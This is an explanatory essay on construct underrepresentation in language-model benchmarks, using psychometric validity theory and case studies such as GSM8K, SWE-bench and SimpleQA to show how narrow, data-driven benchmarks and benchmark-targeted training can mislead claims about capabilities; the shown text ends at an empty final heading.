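# Construct underrepresentation in language-model benchmarks, and the case for building a theory before a test

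## From a benchmark score to a claim about a capability

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models and support claims about what they can do. A score shows only that a model gave the expected answer to, for example, 900 questions out of 1,000. The claims tend to be broader, such as that the model can reason, or that it has a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Such a claim can be wrong even when the score is accurate, because the questions cover only a narrow part of the ability. Psychologists call this flaw construct underrepresentation, and they worried about it in tests of people long before anyone tested a language model. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) argued that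 benchmark designers should adopt a precaution from psychology and set out a theory of the ability, and of how it relates to other abilities, before writing any questions.

### The links between a score and a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and divides each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon is what the designers want to measure, often something abstract such as reasoning. The task is what the model has to do. The metric is the rule that turns the model's responses into a number, and the claim is what the designers conclude about the phenomenon from that number.

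One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which language models did badly in 2021. The task is to answer word problems, such as how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to know that a dozen is twelve, multiply twice and divide once to get six. Problems take between two and eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and none needs a concept beyond early algebra. The researchers estimate that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

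Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the problems rather than scraping them from the web. Some writers started from seed questions that GPT-3 had generated, but the researchers told all of them not to reuse settings or templates. Other workers then solved every problem from scratch, and the researchers fixed or discarded any with conflicting answers. About 1,000 problems are for testing, and the remaining 7,500 are for training.

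The metric is exact match, which gives a response the point if its final answer is identical to the one in the key. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and in 40.7% it was the only metric. It is easy to apply and leaves no room for a marker's opinion. But it ignores the reasoning before the final answer, so it gives full credit to solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues noted can happen. It can also reject a correct answer when the key is wrong. One of the three sample problems in their paper asks how many sodas remain from three twelve-packs after three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The answer is 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11, so exact match against that key would count the right answer as wrong. Errors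 like this are probably rare. In a second round of checks on a smaller set, workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems.

Neither fault matters much across a thousand problems. The last step, from the score to a claim about a capability, is harder to justify. Cobbe and colleagues described the collection as useful for probing "the informal reasoning ability of large language models", but even an accurate score on problems about cookies and sodas may not support a claim that broad.

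Even a decision that looks technical can change what a score measures. Language models in 2021 often made arithmetic errors, so the researchers trained them to call a calculator, whose result replaced the model's own. The calculator removed part of what the test should measure if mathematical reasoning includes accurate arithmetic, but only an irrelevant source of error if it doesn't. Test data can't settle which is the case, so someone has to decide what mathematical reasoning is.

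### Constructs, facets, items and domains

Psychologists would call mathematical reasoning a construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which shaped much of the later thinking on the subject, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Testers can't observe the attribute directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word in the same sense for AI, where a capability is a construct that people attribute to a language model.

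Most important constructs have parts, called facets. Reasoning, for example, includes deduction, such as working out what follows from two premises, and induction, such as continuing a number sequence. An item is a single question or task in a test. The domain is the full set of tasks or situations the tester wants a score to generalise to. A criterion is an outcome outside the test that the tester hopes to predict from the scores, such as first-year college grades.

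"Domain" can refer to two different things. In its glossary, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes between a construct domain, which is all the related attributes that fall under the construct's label, and a content domain, which is the knowledge and skills set out in a test's specifications. A test can cover its content domain thoroughly and still miss much of the construct domain.

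The claim that a high GSM8K score shows mathematical reasoning rests on two inferences. The first is that performance on the thousand test items represents performance on all the grade-school word problems someone might have written. Bean and colleagues point out that benchmark items in general are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The second inference is that success on word problems indicates mathematical reasoning. More items of the same kind, or a fairer sample of them, would strengthen only the first inference.

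A total score is little help in checking whether either inference holds. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, on which models' average accuracy has kept rising. Nobody can tell from the averages alone whether the models are more capable, the exam is now too easy to separate them, or its questions have leaked into the training data. They compare the usual practice to reporting an exam average while withholding the evidence on how the individual questions functioned.

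### Why psychologists met the problem first

Psychometrics is the discipline that builds and justifies measurements of the mind, mainly through tests, questionnaires and statistics. Francis Galton described it in 1879 as "the art of imposing measurement and number upon operations of the mind". In the Psychometric Society's *What is Psychometrics*, Denny Borsboom describes its task as connecting observations, such as answers on an intelligence test, to theoretical attributes, such as intelligence.

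We can observe a benchmark score but not the capability it is meant to measure. A carpenter who doubts a tape measure can check it against a metal bar of known length. A psychologist who doubts an intelligence test has no such standard and must argue for the test indirectly, from patterns in the scores.

The history of the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, shows how odd such an argument can become. By Cronbach and Meehl's account, psychologists first valued the scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions of them, and would have thrown it out otherwise. By 1955, psychologists trusted the test more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, psychologists looked for whatever had held back the child's schoolwork or distorted the teachers' judgment, rather than concluding that the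 test had failed. The cause might be personality or poor study skills.

Researchers can inspect the inside of a language model, which they cannot do with a child's mind, but so far this has not helped much with broad abilities. Freiesleben observes that researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or the handling of a particular place name, and that results for anything as high-level as reasoning remain fragmentary. Benchmark designers therefore must also argue indirectly, from a model's behaviour to its abilities.

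### Four kinds of validation

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association decided what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. It settled on four kinds of validation. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, explained in their 1955 paper how the four differ and when a tester needs each.

Predictive validation suits a tester who cares about a later outcome, called the criterion. The tester gives the test, later measures the criterion on the same people, and correlates the two. An employer has no interest in whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but may be very interested if scores on a block test predict something about their work. Concurrent validation follows the same procedure, but the tester measures the criterion at about the same time as giving the test. It suits a test proposed as a substitute for another,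 such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. In both cases, the tester may have no interest in the test behaviour itself.

In content validation, by contrast, the tester cares about the behaviour that the test itself calls for. The tester defines a universe of items and samples from it systematically. The argument is then largely deductive. Because the test items come from that universe, performance on them represents performance on the rest. This argument depends on whether people accept the universe as a definition of what they want to measure.

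Cronbach and Meehl held that a tester must turn to construct validation when people accept neither an outside criterion nor a defined set of items as a full definition of the quality being tested. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test, X, correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none). The correlation needs no further interpretation if the tester claims only that X predicts sweaty palms. But if the tester also claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

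The tester then finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. No single figure proves that X measures anxiety, and the overall pattern is evidence only if a theory of anxiety predicts it. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct takes its meaning from a stated system of relations, which they called a nomological network.

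The evidence required for GSM8K also depends on how someone wants to use it. A company choosing a model to help children with homework needs predictive evidence that models with higher scores later make fewer mistakes with real pupils. A laboratory that wants to replace the full test with 100 of its problems needs concurrent evidence that the short version ranks models as the long one does. Someone who only wants to know how well a model solves grade-school word problems can rely on content evidence, provided that the test samples such problems fairly. But the claim about multi-step mathematical reasoning requires construct validation, because no list of problems would satisfy everyone as the whole of mathematical reasoning. Many other benchmarks are in the same position. Where articles defined the phenomenon they were measuring, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested.

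Cronbach and Meehl thought that looking for a better criterion to check a test against often just moves the problem to the criterion. Suppose a tester checks a measure of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and one psychiatrist has rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is itself based on a small sample of behaviour and has no more authority than the test. The same problem arises when benchmarks are checked against each other, as they were in 35.2% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues. Agreement with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon is about as convincing as the case that the other benchmark is valid.

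### What it is that can be valid

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validation as one of four kinds of validation and did not rank it above the others. Forty years later, Messick folded the other three into it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. In his view, evidence about a test's content or the criteria it predicts counts because it bears on what the scores mean. Construct validity in this broad sense is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Bean and colleagues define it in nearly the same way for benchmarks, as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon. That degree can change as the evidence changes.

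Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. Cronbach and Meehl had already expressed this idea in 1955, when they wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". Messick tied it to the fact that a score depends on the respondent and the setting as well as the items. Validity therefore has to be judged for each claim based on a GSM8K score, not for GSM8K itself. The evidence may support the claim that a model solves most grade-school word problems but leave open whether it reasons well, even if both claims rest on the same score. The respondent matters too, because a model that was trained on the test problems and one that has never seen them could earn identical scores, and it would be a mistake to interpret those scores in the same way.

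Messick named two main threats to the interpretation of a test score: the test may cover too little of the construct, or the score may also reflect something else. The first is especially easy to overlook with language models, because benchmarks are often labelled with words for human abilities. Freiesleben points out that when people hear that a model can reason, they understand the word as they would for a person. They expect a good reasoner to handle both a mathematics problem and a complicated legal case, and probably to have a good memory, but GSM8K contains no legal cases. For any benchmark with such a label, one can ask which parts of the ability its items leave out. Freiesleben's proposal raises the harder question of whether the designers would have included those parts if they had first written down a theory of the ability.

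## What construct underrepresentation is, and what it does to a score

In 1995 Messick defined construct underrepresentation as the flaw of a test that is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". He contrasted it with construct-irrelevant variance, where a test is too broad and people score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the construct. A reasoning test made up only of arithmetic problems underrepresents reasoning. If some people fail because the problems use vocabulary they don't know, the scores also contain construct-irrelevant variance.

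Every test leaves something out, so the definition depends on the word "important". Messick suggested judging importance by what people do in the area, or by what distinguishes experts in it. These standards can give different results. Most people who use mathematics are splitting bills or comparing prices, while mathematicians stand out for their ability to prove things. A test of mathematical ability without proofs therefore has a small gap by the first standard and a serious gap by the second.

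Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers fail questions they know the answer to. One of his examples of irrelevant easiness is a musician who takes a sight-reading exam and happens to know the piece. For language models, format requirements can create irrelevant difficulty. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which some models have trouble producing even when they can answer the question.

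Messick thought both threats, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, are present in every assessment. They are hard to reduce together, because filling a gap can bring in something irrelevant. For example, adding legal cases to a reasoning benchmark would make it less narrow, but a model might then fail because it doesn't know the law.

### Other flaws that look similar

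A benchmark is contaminated when its test items have entered a model's training data, so that the model can answer from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an extreme case involving GSM8K. The researchers gave a Baidu model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Over many runs, it wrote out 80.1% of the test items word for word with their answers, none of which were in the prompts. If those items count as wrong, the model's score falls from 91.21 to 17.21. The lower score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, since the two scores imply that it answered about 86% of the remaining items correctly, though it may have seen those too. In Messick's terms, contamination is irrelevant easiness, as with the musician who already knows the piece. New word problems would fix the contamination, but the benchmark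 would be just as narrow as before.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest observed and nobody can reliably tell those models apart. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems on which the best models have nearly identical scores. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count may be too high, because their formula treats a benchmark with 1,000 items as if it had only about 32. On a 1,000-item benchmark, scores of 94% for the best model and 90% for the fifth-best would count as high saturation, although that gap is well beyond ordinary sampling error. Saturation can be good news when a benchmark covers its whole construct, because it means that models have mastered the construct, but on a narrow benchmark they may have mastered only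 the part it tests.

When an answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for a correct answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects. They confirmed 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. The experts who made the corrections had to preserve what each question was meant to test, so the revised exam is more accurate but covers nothing new.

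An unreliable test gives a different score each time. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, has only 30 questions. If a model gets half of them right in a single attempt, its score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) therefore averages AIME scores over 32 runs, which evens out the luck in each run but not the luck in which questions the exam contains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that even a perfectly repeatable score can come from a test that leaves out much of its construct. For example, Bean and colleagues note that AIME's organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because contestants can't use calculators. AIME scores therefore can't predict how a model copes with larger numbers, even when averaged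 over many runs.

All four of these flaws leave traces in a benchmark's items or in models' responses to them. Contaminated models reproduce test questions, saturated scores bunch together, and unreliable scores change between runs. Wrong answer keys show up in the pattern of answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged suspicious items with a statistical model that relates each answer to the respondent's ability and the item's properties. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Construct underrepresentation leaves no such trace, because the missing questions produce no responses to analyse. Designers can find it only by comparing the test with some account of the construct. The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* recommends an outline of the test for this purpose, which should make it obvious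 if an important part is missing.

A single benchmark can have several of these flaws, and fixing some may not fix the others. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model must resolve a real issue, such as a bug, in one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. That means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. All the frontier models it checked could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. But Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*,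 observe that SWE-bench Pro also consists of resolving issues. Switching to it makes the scores more trustworthy but still leaves out the other kinds of work that programmers do.

### Hard cases for the definition

Whether a test is too narrow depends on how its construct is defined. Messick gave the example of a mathematics test that awards marks for explaining a solution clearly. If the construct is mathematical knowledge, communication skill is arguably irrelevant, and the marks for it add construct-irrelevant variance. But in 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set out a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes both knowledge and communication. A test of mathematical power that ignores explanations is too narrow. In Messick's view, whether to treat a skill as part of the construct depends on how good the evidence and arguments for including it are.

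Output formats raise the same question for language models. A model that reasons correctly but produces broken JSON should not lose marks on a test of reasoning. But Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designers counted producing structured output as one part of a model's "agentic capabilities", meaning its ability to carry out tasks by itself. That makes sense because an agent often has to pass its output to another program, which can't read broken JSON. Removing all formatting demands to make that test fairer would have removed a facet of the construct.

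A GSM8K score is much better evidence about grade-school arithmetic than about reasoning in general, so one way to fix construct underrepresentation is to keep the test and narrow the claim. Bean and colleagues recommend a version of this when they advise designers to state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they have excluded. Narrowing the claim to performance on the test itself always removes the underrepresentation, because the test then covers everything the claim is about.

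Narrowing the claim is honest and takes little work, but it has two limits. People usually care about the broad ability, so a claim narrow enough to be safe may be of little use to them. The claim may also get broader as people summarize and repeat it, and a careful statement of scope in the original paper does little to stop this. Shibaev and colleagues trace an example involving Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model. Its developers reported results on eight kinds of coding task, five of which resembled SWE-bench, and summed them up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company's blog then took a single comparison, 67% on SWE-bench against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and concluded that Chinese models were winning.

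A test may also include every topic and still miss the mental processes that make up the ability. Messick pointed out that "representative" has two meanings: the tasks can be a fair sample of all the tasks in the domain, or they can call on the same processes as the real activity. A written driving exam could cover every situation a driver might meet and so be representative in the first sense, but not in the second, because it doesn't involve operating a car.

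Language-model benchmarks have had this problem. Some give a model two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, which seems to require logical inference. But as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) recounts, McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that a family of models relied on surface cues in such tests. A model might, for example, answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Adding sentences on more topics would not have helped. Because covering more topics does not ensure that a test draws on the processes it is meant to sample, Messick wanted evidence that people taking the test use them. They could think aloud, or researchers could record their eye movements or how long they take over each step.

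This seems to be an example of both of Messick's flaws. The shared words make the items easy for a reason irrelevant to the construct, and they also mean the test never requires logical inference, which is a missing facet. In practice it matters little which description we choose, because removing the cue would fix both problems.

### How well two facets can stand in for five

A narrow test may still be a good guide to the whole construct if the construct's facets are correlated. We can use algebra to calculate how good a guide it is. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

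Suppose a construct has K equally important facets, and we know how good each model in a large group is at each one. We standardise each facet so that its scores have variance 1 across the models. Every pair of facets has the same correlation, r. The construct, C, is the sum of all K facets, and the test score, T, is the sum of the m facets that the test covers. For now, we assume that the test measures those facets without error.

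The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. T has m facets, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of r with each of the other m − 1, so

variance of T = m(1 + (m − 1)r)

and by the same reasoning

variance of C = K(1 + (K − 1)r).

To find the covariance between T and C, we take each tested facet in turn. It appears in C itself, which contributes 1, and it has a covariance of r with each of the other K − 1 facets in C. Adding this up over the m tested facets gives

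covariance of T and C = m(1 + (K − 1)r).

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. After cancelling, we get

correlation of T and C = √( m(1 + (K − 1)r) / [K(1 + (m − 1)r)] ).

With five facets, the formula gives these correlations between the test and the construct:

| Facets tested | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
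| 2 of 5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the facets are only weakly related, at r = 0.2, a test of two facets has a correlation of 0.77 with the construct, so it accounts for 60% of the construct's variance (0.77 squared). At r = 0.8, the correlation is 0.97 and the test accounts for 93%. Even a test of one facet then correlates more strongly with the construct than a test of three facets does at r = 0.2. Whether a narrow benchmark is misleading depends heavily on r, which researchers try to estimate from the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

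Adding more items on the same two facets can't raise the correlation above these figures. The number of items does not even appear in the formula, because we assumed that the test already measures its facets perfectly. Real tests have random errors, which shrink as items are added. If the errors in one item have a variance of v, then averaging n items per facet adds v/n to the variance of each facet score, and the variance of T becomes

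m(1 + (m − 1)r + v/n).

The covariance with C stays the same, because random errors are unrelated to the construct. The correlation is therefore always below the figure in the table and approaches it as n grows.

When v is 12.5, a set of 50 items measures a facet with a reliability of 0.8. With r at 0.2, a test with 100 items on two facets then correlates 0.70 with the construct. Expanding it to 1,000 items on the same two facets raises the correlation to 0.767, just short of the limit of 0.775. But 100 items spread evenly over all five facets give 0.86, so in this example covering every facet helps more than writing ten times as many items on two of them.

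### Wrong levels and wrong ranks

Scores can be too high or too low even when they correlate very highly with the construct. Suppose every model is 30 points worse on each of the three untested facets than on the two tested ones. The test would then rank the models perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but it would overstate every model's construct score by 18 points. That error would matter to someone deciding whether any of the models is good enough, though not to someone who only wants to choose the best one.

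Ranks go wrong when models have different profiles. Here are three models with scores out of 100, where the construct score is the average of all five facets:

| Model | Two tested facets | Three untested facets | Test score | Construct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 90 | 66 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 50 | 74 |

Model A leads model B by 10 points on the test but trails it by 14 on the construct. Model C is better than A overall but comes last on the test, far behind A. A narrow test can therefore underrate a model as easily as overrate one. Messick also mentions the harm of underrating, where someone scores low because the test left out what would have let them show their competence.

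The construct scores in the table depend on the choice to average the facets, which lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Messick raised this issue with an algebra test for placing students in courses, where a total score lets skill in some parts of algebra offset a lack of skill in others. He suggested that requiring a minimum in each part might be better. If a model reasons only as well as its weakest facet allows, A's construct score is 50 and B's is still 80, so the test's error for A grows from 24 points to 40.

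Suppose the developers of model A improve its two tested facets by 10 points each and change nothing else. Its test score rises by 10, to 100. Its construct score rises by only 4, to 70, because only two of the five facets improved (10 × 2/5 = 4). Under the weakest-facet rule, the construct score does not rise.

A narrow test also makes it easier to overtake a rival. Suppose a fourth model scores 78 on all five facets, and its developers can add 10 points to any facet they train it on. On the two-facet test, training on one facet is enough to beat model B, by 83 to 80. On a test of all five facets, the same training only ties model B at 80, so the developers must improve a second facet to win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model at the top of a real benchmark made up of many datasets, treating the datasets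 as voters and the models as candidates.

### Why a gap can stay hidden until training targets the test

When facets are highly correlated, there is little reason to worry about the untested ones. Suppose again that the test covers two of five facets with r at 0.8, and that scores are equally spread out on each facet. If one model is 10 points ahead of another on the test, we should expect it to be about 9.3 points ahead on the construct. (The slope is 0.93, the square of the correlation between test and construct scores.) In a group of models like this, the test score is a good substitute for the construct, and testing all five facets might look like a waste of money.

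But the correlation only reflects how models have differed in the past. If they differed mostly because some were larger or had more training data, all facets of the construct will tend to rise together. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two models are far apart, such as a leading model and a small one, a large and consistent gap on a benchmark is often a reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability. Training aimed at the benchmark creates a different kind of gap. It adds 10 points to the test score and 4 to the construct, while anyone who relies on the old correlation will expect the construct to rise by 9.3.

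The stronger the old correlation, the larger this mistake. If r had been 0.2, people would have inferred a 6-point lead on the construct from a 10-point lead on the test, and the targeted gain would have fallen short by 2 points instead of more than 5. If the facets had been unrelated, people would have expected 4 points and got 4. A high correlation therefore makes a narrow test more informative about models that weren't trained for it, but more misleading about models that were.

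*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summed up by saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Schools had this problem long before AI developers did. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging whether gains are real when a lot depends on the scores. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) added that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation, so even carefully designed tests can have this problem.

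The best evidence for language models comes from coding. Shibaev and colleagues took publicly available models whose developers had trained them on SWE-bench-style tasks, and tested them on three other kinds of work in Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. If the training had improved their general ability to program, they should have done better at these tasks too, especially in a codebase the benchmark draws on. They showed little or no improvement on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems. The new tasks may not have measured everything the models had learned, because the models had been trained as agents that explore a codebase over many steps, and the new tasks gave them a single attempt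 without tools. But when the researchers trained models on one of their own three tasks, the gains did not carry over to the other two, which used the same single-attempt format.

The illustration held the untested facets constant, but they may get worse. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) followed a model through 900 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers. The model's accuracy rose by 4.91 points on mathematics and fell by 1.11 points in other areas. The gap between these two changes grew from about 2 points after the first 100 steps to 6 by the end. If we put these figures into the illustration, with mathematics as the two tested facets, the construct rises by only 1.3 points.

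Other studies have found that mathematics training helps in some areas. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), it raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.07 to 24.08 but made the model worse at coding. But in *When Domains Interact* (2026), puzzle performance hardly improved unless the model trained on puzzles, while mathematics improved with training in several other subjects. The results probably depend on the model and the puzzles used, and they give no general rule for what happens to the facets that a benchmark leaves out.

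Training may not improve even the facets that a benchmark tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leaked test items from "benchmaxxing", where developers optimise for a benchmark without having its test items, for example by generating similar problems. It reports that the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks in their original form, but 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code were slightly different. The altered tasks may be harder, but a drop of almost 16 points suggests that part of the original score reflected familiarity with those particular tasks. A developer who sees a 10-point gain on a benchmark can't tell from the score whether the model improved on the whole construct, only on the tested facets, or only on tasks like those it trained on. Finding out requires testing the model before and after training, both on new items for the facets it trained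 on and on the facets that the benchmark leaves out.

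## Why benchmarks built from available data leave parts out

Freiesleben observes that language-model researchers often choose data because the data are available, not because they are representative. Before a task can become a benchmark item, someone must have recorded it as text, and the designers must have permission to use that text. They also need an answer that a program can check, and they usually want a task that is hard for current models. Each condition is sensible, but some kinds of work fail them far more often than others, and these are usually the parts a benchmark leaves out.

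### From a programmer's work to a benchmark item

SWE-bench, the larger set of coding tasks from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, is a good example because its designers documented every step. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks that would "stump existing models" but whose solutions were easy to verify. They looked on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. When a user reports an issue, a programmer can respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The researchers started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages, checked that the licences allowed free use, and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects.

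Public pull requests leave out much of what programmers do. Programmers don't file pull requests for conversations with customers about what to build, or for decisions to abandon a feature. Most companies also keep their code private.

The researchers then kept only accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, which left 11,407 candidates. Tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and the benchmark uses them to grade a model's solutions. The researchers ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, because a model could not guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

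These rules make the scoring fairer, but they also exclude some kinds of work. When a programmer rewrites tangled code to do the same thing more clearly, no failing test starts to pass. The rule about names removes many tasks that require designing something new for others to use. A programmer can also ask the person who reported a bug what they meant, but in SWE-bench the model gets a fixed description.

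Even in the tasks that remain, the tests check only part of the work. Any fix that passes them gets full marks, but Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human fixes often improved the code's structure and prevented future problems, while models solved the immediate problem with little regard for style.

The need for a checkable answer also limited how much data the researchers could use. Examples for training a model did not need to be scored, so the researchers dropped the requirement for tests when collecting them. They gathered 19,000 examples from 37 other projects and noted that dropping the requirement allowed a much larger collection.

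Available data can also lead a benchmark to cover skills that someone inventing problems might never have included. Jimenez and colleagues point out that earlier coding benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly consisted of self-contained problems that take a few lines to solve. Because they used real issues, their benchmark also tests whether a model can navigate a codebase with thousands of files.

### Why collecting more does not help

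If tasks dropped out at random, the benchmark would be a small but fair sample of the domain. Whether it is fair depends on the pass rate, meaning the fraction of tasks that meet all the conditions. For any kind of work,

share of the benchmark = share of the domain × (its pass rate ÷ the overall pass rate).

The shares stay the same only if every kind of work has the same pass rate. The figures that Jimenez and colleagues give for each project show how far apart the rates can be:

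| Project | Pull requests collected | Tasks kept | Pass rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 850 | 5.0% | 18% | 37% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 184 | 1.1% | 18% | 8% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 2,294 | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |

Django, a web framework, and Matplotlib, a charting library, began with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django ended up with more than four times as many tasks. One likely reason is that a program can check whether a website returns the right text more easily than whether a chart looks right. Pictures also appear in the issues for 32% of Matplotlib's tasks, compared with 2% across the benchmark.

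Differences in pass rates compound when tasks must meet several conditions. Suppose two kinds of work are equally common, and each of four conditions keeps 80% of the first kind but only 40% of the second. About 41% of the first kind passes all four, but less than 3% of the second, so the second kind shrinks from half of the domain to 6% of the benchmark. Collecting ten times as many tasks in the same way would leave it at 6%. If none of the second kind could pass one of the conditions, it would be absent from the benchmark however many tasks were collected.

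Designers can relax some conditions and keep others. SWE-bench was entirely in Python, a limitation its designers acknowledged. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. It has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It also draws on some private code. But as OpenAI explains, its designers still used a program to extract tasks from the history of code changes, and models still succeed by passing tests. The share of public tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

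### What a checkable answer leaves out

Benchmarks outside programming have the same problem. BIG-Bench Hard, a popular benchmark, consists of 23 difficult tasks that its designers selected because a program could mark them by multiple choice or exact match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that such tasks give no partial credit for answering "I don't know". A model that gives this answer when it is uncertain therefore scores no better than one that guesses wrongly.

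A more recent example is *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making. Its designers selected public datasets that support a decision with "explicit options and a checkable answer", and added new tasks whose answers a program can compute. But people who make difficult decisions often have to think of the options themselves, and may never find out whether they chose well. A benchmark that supplies the options and scores each choice against a known answer leaves out both difficulties.

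Writing new questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because writers also tend to choose what is easy to find and check. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 factual questions, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) examined all of them in *Whose Facts Count?* and found 117 that ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, all written by one contributor. These make up 2.7% of the benchmark and almost a third of its questions about the Global South, so a count by region would greatly overstate how much of the world's knowledge SimpleQA covers. A founding date suits the format because an official record settles it. The place's earlier history, which people may have passed down orally or may disagree about, is much harder to turn into a question with one answer.

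*Beyond Questions* (2026) describes a related "availability bias", in which a benchmark made of questions can reveal only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. It proposes prompting a model for all its knowledge of a subject, such as Martin Luther King, and checking each statement against reference material. The model's answer then determines which facts are checked, but a fact can still be checked only if someone has written it down.

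### How common the practice is

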